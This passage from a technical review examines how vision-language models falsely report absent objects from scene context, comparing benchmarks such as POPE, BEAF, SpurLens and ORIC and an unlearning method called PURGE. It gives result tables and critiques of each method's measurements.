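Accuracy depends on the type of question more in some recent results than in others. The table's Qwen3-VL scores come from *To See or To Please* (2026), and the other scores come from *Cognitive Pivot Points and Visual Anchoring* (2026). R1-Onevision and VL-Cogito are trained to reason before they answer.

| Model | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92.0 | 88.5 | 85.0 |
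| Qwen3-VL-32B | 91.5 | 88.0 | 81.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.4 | 82.5 | 82.3 |
| R1-Onevision | 83.9 | 83.3 | 81.8 |
| VL-Cogito | 84.0 | 83.5 | 84.1 |

The larger Qwen3-VL scored ten points lower on adversarial questions than on random ones, and its share of "yes" answers rose by the same amount, from 41.5 to 51.5 percent. Additional false reports would produce this pattern. The 3.5-point difference between the two Qwen3-VL models on adversarial questions is less certain, because each set had only 200 questions and the difference amounts to seven answers.

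Context could affect Qwen2.5-VL-7B and VL-Cogito even though their scores are flat. If most of a model's errors are missed objects, changing which absent objects the questions ask about has little effect on accuracy. Another study's precision and recall for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on adversarial COCO questions imply that it missed 19 percent of present objects but answered yes for only 5 percent of absent ones. Those rates would put its accuracy at about 88 percent, nearly six points above the value in the table.

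POPE scores for the same model often differ between papers. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) collected published adversarial F1 scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B and found values from 73.5 to 82.1. None of the source papers explained how they converted the model's output into "yes" or "no". This step may not account for the whole spread, but the spread is as large as many of the drops in score from random to adversarial questions. Comparing question sets within one study is therefore safer. In the 2026 paper's own run, false reports rose from 2.9 percent on random questions to 7.5 percent on popular ones and 12.1 percent on adversarial ones.

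### Removing most of the image tokens

In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) randomly deleted image tokens before they reached the language model, then asked POPE's questions. Deleting 75 percent of the tokens lowered the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL by only about 3 percent. Two larger models did slightly better with a quarter of the tokens deleted than with none deleted. Without an image, most models fell to 50 percent accuracy, so they need the image.

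Random deletion rarely removes a whole object, so the deletion results do not establish that the models answer from the general scene. An object in Schaumlöffel and colleagues' COCO images covers 46 of LLaVA's tokens on average, and the chance of losing all 46 is about 0.75^46, or two in a million. For an object that covers five tokens, the chance is 24 percent. The deletion also takes place after the encoder, so the remaining tokens may contain information that the encoder spread from the deleted ones, as Lan and colleagues acknowledge.

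One argument is that changes to the image itself give similar results, but these changes were considerably more damaging. Blacking out 75 percent of the picture lowered LLaVA's accuracy from 94 to 76 percent. That is still well above chance, which shows that POPE often requires little detail, but it doesn't show whether the correct answers came from remaining parts of the object or from its surroundings. The accuracy figures also combine false reports with missed objects.

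Part of the problem could be the yes/no format, which forces a model to give a definite answer even when it rates a boat as merely likely. Lan and colleagues therefore added "unknown" as a third answer. Without an image, six of the seven models never chose it, and the seventh chose it 11 percent of the time. Under strong noise, two models chose it about 80 percent of the time. The option evidently helps only some models express uncertainty.

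### Absent objects chosen by CLIP

POPE chooses absent objects using dataset statistics, not the image itself. In *What Makes "Good" Distractors for Object Hallucination Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models?*, Xie, Xiao and colleagues (2025) used CLIP to choose them from the image. They scored each absent category by the similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the image and of the category's name, then asked about the highest-scoring categories. For the empty berth, "boat" would probably score high because CLIP can use the water and the quay, which COCO has no labels for.

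The benchmark, called HOPE, uses 2,000 photographs from Objects365, with six present and six absent objects per photograph. The table shows the precision of yes/no answers in percent:

| Model | Co-occurrence | Similar name | CLIP and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 8B | 81.9 | 76.5 | 71.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 81.2 | 77.7 | 72.4 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 85.9 | 80.9 | 76.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 86.8 | 85.3 | 81.4 |
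| InternVL2.5 8B | 84.5 | 81.8 | 77.7 |
| InternVL3 8B | 83.7 | 80.1 | 77.0 |

The middle column uses absent objects whose names have CLIP text embeddings close to those of present objects, as a stand-in for visual similarity. Precision was 5 to 10 points lower with these objects than with objects chosen by co-occurrence. The models falsely reported 16 to 31 percent of the objects chosen by CLIP similarity, compared with 11 to 19 percent of those chosen by co-occurrence.

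The larger drop in the paper's abstract, 9 to 23 percent, comes from false descriptions of objects that are in the image, such as the wrong colour for a car, not from absent objects. When Xie and colleagues combined the three ways of choosing absent objects, precision fell to between 55 and 68 percent, probably because there were more chances for a false "yes" rather than because the questions were harder. The combined set seems to contain about three times as many absent objects as present ones.

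Xie and colleagues attribute the success of CLIP's choices to ambiguous content in the image. But a high score for the whole image may equally come from the general scene, or from an object that is present but unlabelled. Missing labels are a particular concern because the unlabelled objects that match an image best are the most likely to be in it. *RePOPE* found more missing labels when the supposedly absent objects were more plausible, and Xie and colleagues mention manual checks only for the false descriptions.

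The results also don't show where in the model the error starts. CLIP and a vision-language model may both assign "boat" to a harbour because their encoders learned the same association, or CLIP may be good at predicting what a language model would guess from a correct view of the scene. In either case, POPE and HOPE record the same false "yes", and CHAIR the same false word. All three also compare different objects, such as a boat and a giraffe, which differ in frequency, size and the number of things that resemble them. Researchers can hold these constant only by asking about the same object and changing the picture.

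## Asking models about objects that have been removed

A researcher can ask LLaVA whether there is a boat in a harbour photograph, erase the boat, and ask again. The object asked about, the wording and nearly all of the scene stay the same, whereas POPE has to compare questions about different objects, such as boats and giraffes. If LLaVA still answers "yes" and no trace of the boat remains, the cause can't be a visible boat or broadcast information. The remaining explanations are context inference, a lookalike such as a buoy, or a habit of answering "yes" to any question of this kind.

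### Before and after in BEAF

*BEAF* (Moon, Nam and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that pairs photographs with edited copies from which objects have been removed. It contains 500 COCO photographs, from the same part of the dataset as POPE's, and 1,727 edited images, each with every object of one category erased. An inpainting network made the first version of each edit, then annotators sorted the results and retouched the poor ones by hand.

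Four of the measures use only questions about the removed object. If N is the number of these questions, and n(yes, no) is how often a model answers "yes" before the removal and "no" after it, then

True understanding: TU = 100 · n(yes, no) / N

Ignorance: IG = 100 · n(no, yes) / N

Positive stubbornness: SB_p = 100 · n(yes, yes) / N

Negative stubbornness: SB_n = 100 · n(no, no) / N

These always add up to 100. Indecision covers the M questions about all other objects, for which the correct answer stays the same:

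ID = 100 · n(answer changes) / M

In the harbour, the outcomes would look like this:

| Question | Boat at the quay | Boat erased | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a boat? | yes | no | true understanding |
| Is there a boat? | no | yes | ignorance |
| Is there a boat? | yes | yes | positive stubbornness |
| Is there a boat? | no | no | negative stubbornness |
| Is there a bench? (visible in both) | yes | no | indecision |

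Context inference raises positive stubbornness (SB_p), but so does a tendency to answer "yes". A model that answers "yes" to every question scores 100 on SB_p and 0 on indecision. A model that infers a boat from every harbour and makes no other mistakes would get the same scores. Negative stubbornness mostly counts objects that the model already missed in the original image.

Moon and colleagues interpret indecision as a sign of random answers, but context can also cause it. In one of their examples, erasing a couch made the model Shikra answer wrongly about a book that was still in the picture. Shikra may have relied partly on the couch to recognize the book.

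To separate context from habit, we can compare the removed objects with other absent objects. BEAF's published totals allow this, assuming that each edited image has one question about the removed object. The last column of the table is calculated in this way, and all values are percentages:

| Model | TU | SB_p | SB_n | ID | "Yes" for other absent objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 32.6 | 61.3 | 6.0 | 5.6 | 21 |
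| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 24.3 | 72.0 | 3.5 | 6.4 | 29 |
| InstructBLIP 7B | 33.5 | 51.3 | 14.6 | 5.2 | 14 |
| InstructBLIP 13B | 11.1 | 84.4 | 4.2 | 6.1 | 34 |
| Shikra 7B | 52.7 | 31.2 | 15.7 | 5.7 | 10 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 7B | 24.6 | 72.1 | 3.3 | 7.0 | 39 |

Every model said "yes" more often for removed objects than for other absent objects, by 21 to 50 points. A habit of answering "yes" can't explain this difference, because it would affect both kinds of object equally. Habit still matters, especially for mPLUG-Owl2, which said "yes" to 39 percent of the other absent objects. But those objects come from POPE and some of them fit the scene, so the last column overstates the effect of habit. The remaining difference could include the effects of lookalikes and leftover traces as well as context.

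LLaVA's rates are close to the 56 to 70 percent that Schaumlöffel and colleagues measured after automatic removal. So hand retouching doesn't seem to eliminate the effect, although the two studies used different images.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because all the models date from 2023. They show that a model can score well on yes/no questions and still include absent objects in its descriptions. Shikra had the highest true understanding score, but 77.0 percent of its descriptions of BEAF images included an absent object, compared with 67.5 percent for the smaller InstructBLIP.

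### Removing the objects that a model expects

BEAF removes objects whether or not the rest of the scene makes them likely. Wu, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *AUTOHALLUSION*, instead remove the object that the tested model's own language component expects most. They list the objects in a scene, such as a monitor, a desk and a keyboard, and ask the language component about each one without showing it the picture. They then choose

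q* = argmin over q of Σ_c d(f(c, q), y_q)

Here f(c, q) is the answer about object q when the text mentions object c, y_q is the correct answer for the original scene, and d measures how far apart the two answers are. Since q is in the original scene, a small sum means that the other objects strongly suggest it. If the sums were 0.3 for the keyboard and 1.5 for a potted plant, the method would erase the keyboard. The image generator DALL-E 2 fills the gap.

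The method used by Wu and colleagues counts a hallucination if a model answers wrongly or contradicts itself. A contradiction counts even if the removal failed, because "yes" and "no" can't both be right for the same image. They report success rates for inducing hallucinations of 97.7 percent on generated scenes and 98.7 percent on real ones, for models including GPT-4V and LLaVA-1.5. These rates combine removal with two strategies that insert objects, so they don't measure how often models report a removed object.

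Choosing objects by what the language component expects doesn't locate the error there, since the encoder may have learned the same associations.

Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ReactBench*, published in May 2026, tested newer models. Their "Relational Erasure" task starts from pairs of objects that often occur in a particular relation, such as wheels under a skateboard, and erases one of the two. It has 1,595 edited images with 12 questions each. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when models answered directly and when they first wrote out their reasoning:

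| Model | Direct | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 64.5 | 58.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | not tested | 60.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 55.6 | 47.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | 51.6 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 50.1 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 48.0 | 46.4 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 29.3 | 43.8 |

Neither size nor novelty guarantees a better score. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL did slightly better than Qwen3.5-27B, which is newer and much larger.

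Many of the questions are misleading, so not every wrong answer comes from context inference. One asks whether there are wheels or chicken wings under the skateboard, when the correct answer is neither. Average accuracy was 31.6 percent on questions of this type and 57.8 percent on direct questions. Accuracy was 69.3 percent when the question first mentioned what is normal, for example that skateboards usually have four wheels, but such a reminder may hint that something is unusual. The scores cover only the edited images, so they don't show whether a model's answer changed when the object was removed.

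Zhou, Jia and colleagues then sorted the errors that models made after writing out their reasoning. The examples in this table are illustrations:

| Cause | Example | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Attached part | wheels on a skateboard | 26.9% |
| Role in an activity | a ball for someone about to throw | 33.2% |
| Scene association | a boat in a harbour | 34.8% |
| Other or unclear | | 5.1% |

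A language model assigned these causes by reading the written reasoning. A model that writes "harbours usually have boats" may have reached its answer another way, and the text can't show whether the encoder had already represented a boat. The shares also depend on how many images of each kind the benchmark contains, so they don't support the paper's conclusion that activities and scenes have a stronger effect than attached parts. Supporting that conclusion would require an error rate for each kind of image.

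### Natural photographs with and without a cue

Editing is not the only way to test for context inference. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, use unedited photographs that all lack the object and differ in whether they show something that usually accompanies it. For a bird, such a cue might be a feeder. They define

HR_s = P("yes" | object absent, cue present)

HR_c = P("yes" | object absent, cue absent)

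HR Gap = HR_s − HR_c

If a model reports a bird in 20 of 100 photographs with an empty feeder and in 3 of 100 without a feeder, the gap is 17 percentage points. A fixed tendency to answer "yes" raises both rates, so subtracting one from the other removes much of its effect.

GPT-4 first proposes up to 32 cues for each object. An object detector then scores every photograph for each cue, and the researchers question the model about the photographs with the highest and lowest scores, 100 of each for COCO. They report the cue with the largest gap. For LLaVA and birds, this was indeed the feeder. The average rates, in percent, were:

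| Model | COCO, cue | COCO, no cue | ImageNet, cue | ImageNet, no cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 13.5 | 1.8 | 12.1 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 6.8 | 0.3 | 18.8 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.2 11B | 18.1 | 3.8 | 9.0 | 0.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 21.8 | 2.7 | 18.4 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.2 | 1.4 | 5.2 | 0.2 |

On COCO, the gaps range from 6.5 points for Qwen3.5 to 19.2 for LLaVA, so context inference also occurs in unedited photographs.

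The size of the gaps is less certain, because the largest of many gaps is likely to be inflated by chance. Suppose a model gives a false "yes" for 5 percent of photographs whether or not they show a cue. The difference between two groups of 100 would still vary by about 3 percentage points by chance, and the largest of 20 independent differences would average almost 6. Hosseini and colleagues compared their results with random rankings and concluded that the gaps are real. To estimate their size without this bias, one could choose the cue using half the photographs and measure the gap on the other half.

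Missing labels are another risk, since a small bird near a feeder is easy to overlook. The researchers excluded keyboards, dining tables and sports balls for this reason.

When Hosseini and colleagues told models to focus on details and ignore misleading backgrounds, LLaVA's rate of false reports on photographs with a cue rose from 12.5 to 24.6 percent, and the rates for Qwen2-VL and Llama also rose. Asking for a description first reduced LLaVA's rate to 5.6 percent, but the model then recognised fewer objects that were present without their usual cue (72.0 percent, down from 85.2).

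### Unexpected objects and missing expected ones

Li, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *ORIC*, also use natural photographs but change the question instead of the picture. In a small experiment, they rewrote 50 POPE questions, keeping the same pictures. Questions about a present object now asked about another present object that fits the scene less well, and questions about an absent object now asked about another absent object that fits it better. For a baseball field, a question about a visible bat became one about a visible vehicle. The four models tested had average F1 scores between 96 and 100 on the original questions and between 58 and 61 on the new ones.

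Li, Ling and colleagues attribute this drop purely to the mismatch between object and scene. But the new objects may also differ in size and appearance. In one example, the picture contains a cow, and the question changes from asking about a truck to asking about a sheep, which looks far more like a cow than a truck does.

The full benchmark has 2,000 questions about 1,000 COCO photographs. For the absent objects, CLIP finds a similar photograph and ranks the missing objects by how well their names match it. For the present ones, GPT-5 receives a list of the larger objects in the picture and selects smaller objects that it would not expect there. The error rates, in percent, were:

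| Model | Absent object reported | Present object missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11–13 | 29.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 15.3 | 25.5 |
| InternVL3-9B | 17.7 | 28.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 32.4 | 18.5 |

(GPT-5's first value is a range because its published figures differ slightly.) The three newer models missed unexpected objects more often than they reported absent ones. Relying on the surroundings would also lead to this error, as with the missed boat on a trailer, although small objects are also harder to see.

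After reinforcement learning on 600 such questions, Qwen3-VL-8B reported 10.2 percent of the absent objects as present, down from 15.3 percent, and it missed slightly fewer of the present ones.

### Training on object-removed images

*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), from August 2026, uses removal for training as well as testing. In a method called PURGE-D, each COCO photograph provides two training images, one with only the object and one with only its background. Training minimises

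L = L_retain + λ · L_forget + γ · L_neg

The first term rewards "yes" for the object alone, the second penalises "yes" for the background alone, and the third rewards "no" on additional images without the object. Both λ and γ are 1. In the best-performing version, the penalty for a background image is

(2/β) · log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where p is the current probability of "yes", p₀ is its value before training, and β is 0.1. As p falls below p₀, the penalty pushes it down less strongly, which makes the training more stable.

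The training reduced false reports on three kinds of images without the object:

| Test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Object masked out | 61.2% | 12.3% |
| Object removed by inpainting | 64.8% | 15.8% |
| Natural photograph with a typical cue | 56.0% | 14.9% |

The improvement on natural photographs matters most, because a model that had only learned to answer "no" whenever it sees a blank area would not do better on an unedited picture of empty water.

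LLaVA-1.6's descriptions improved too. The share that mentioned an absent object fell from 41.2 to 20.3 percent when training adjusted both the projector and the language model, but only to 38.6 percent when it adjusted the language model alone. The vision encoder stayed frozen, so a probe on it would give the same results before and after training, even though false reports became much rarer.

A related method from the same paper, PURGE-M, provides a better test of whether such training weakens context inference. It selects natural photographs by cue, following SpurLens, and the paper illustrates it with boats and water. The rates of false "yes" answers on its training photographs were:

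| Model | Cue, before | No cue, before | Cue, after | No cue, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 68% | 55% | 41% | 30% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54% | 42% | 37% | 25% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53% | 42% | 42% | 32% |

The gap between photographs with and without the cue fell only from 13 to 11 points for LLaVA and stayed at 12 for Qwen3-VL. False reports became less common both with and without the cue. The models also recognised more of the objects that were present, so they did not simply learn to say "no". PURGE-M seems to have made them more accurate in general without weakening the link between cue and object much. The paper gives no such comparison for PURGE-D.

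The paper's large reported gains on POPE also deserve some caution, because something may have gone wrong in the baseline test. Its figures imply that the untrained LLaVA-1.6 falsely reported about 20 percent of random objects and none of the adversarial ones. By contrast, all 17 models in *RePOPE* falsely reported adversarial objects more often than random ones.

### Control and realism

Edited images allow closer control than natural ones, but editing may leave traces of the removed object. Natural photographs with and without a bird feeder also differ in their gardens, branches and light, any of which might suggest a bird.

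An experiment in SpurLens helps compare the two approaches. Hosseini and colleagues deleted an object's patches from COCO photographs before the vision encoder processed them. LLaVA-1.6 then falsely reported the object in 40.0 percent of photographs with a strong cue and 16.4 percent of those without one. In natural photographs without the object, the rates were 21.8 and 2.7 percent. The model never reported the object on black images, so a habit of answering "yes" does not explain the higher rates. Qwen2-VL and Llama-3.2 also made more false reports after deletion than on natural photographs.

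The authors suspect that the gaps themselves cause the false reports, a known problem with deleting patches. But a photograph that originally contained a bird probably has several other things that suggest one, even if it has no feeder. Edited images may therefore overstate how often context causes false reports in everyday use, because they all show places where the object really was.

### Readings from the encoder

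These studies mainly record models' answers, but three also include an encoder measurement. Moon and colleagues used CLIP to compare the cropped region of each object with the object's name. The average score fell from 53.7 to 47.9 after removal. This helps check the editing, but the crop excludes most of the scene. There is also no score for an unrelated object, so it is unclear how low 47.9 is.

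In a small experiment, ORIC used CLIP to compare whole images with object names. Absent objects that were plausible in the scene had an average score of 22.9, compared with 20.8 for unexpected objects that were present. This is consistent with an encoder that responds to the general scene. However, the two groups contain different objects, and the present ones may have been small, which could also explain the difference.

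Hosseini and colleagues came closest to a probe, averaging all the patch embeddings of each image and training a linear classifier for each object. The classifiers recognised objects about 6 percentage points more often when the usual cues were present, similar to the gap for the complete Qwen2-VL. But every test image for this measure contained the object, so the result shows missed objects, not false readings. The classifiers may also have learned the cues from their own training data, and averaging hides which patches carried the information.

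BEAF's retouched images could also serve as test cases for the experiment that combines object removal with a boat probe. Researchers could compare probe scores between the images where LLaVA still answers "yes" and those where it switches to "no".
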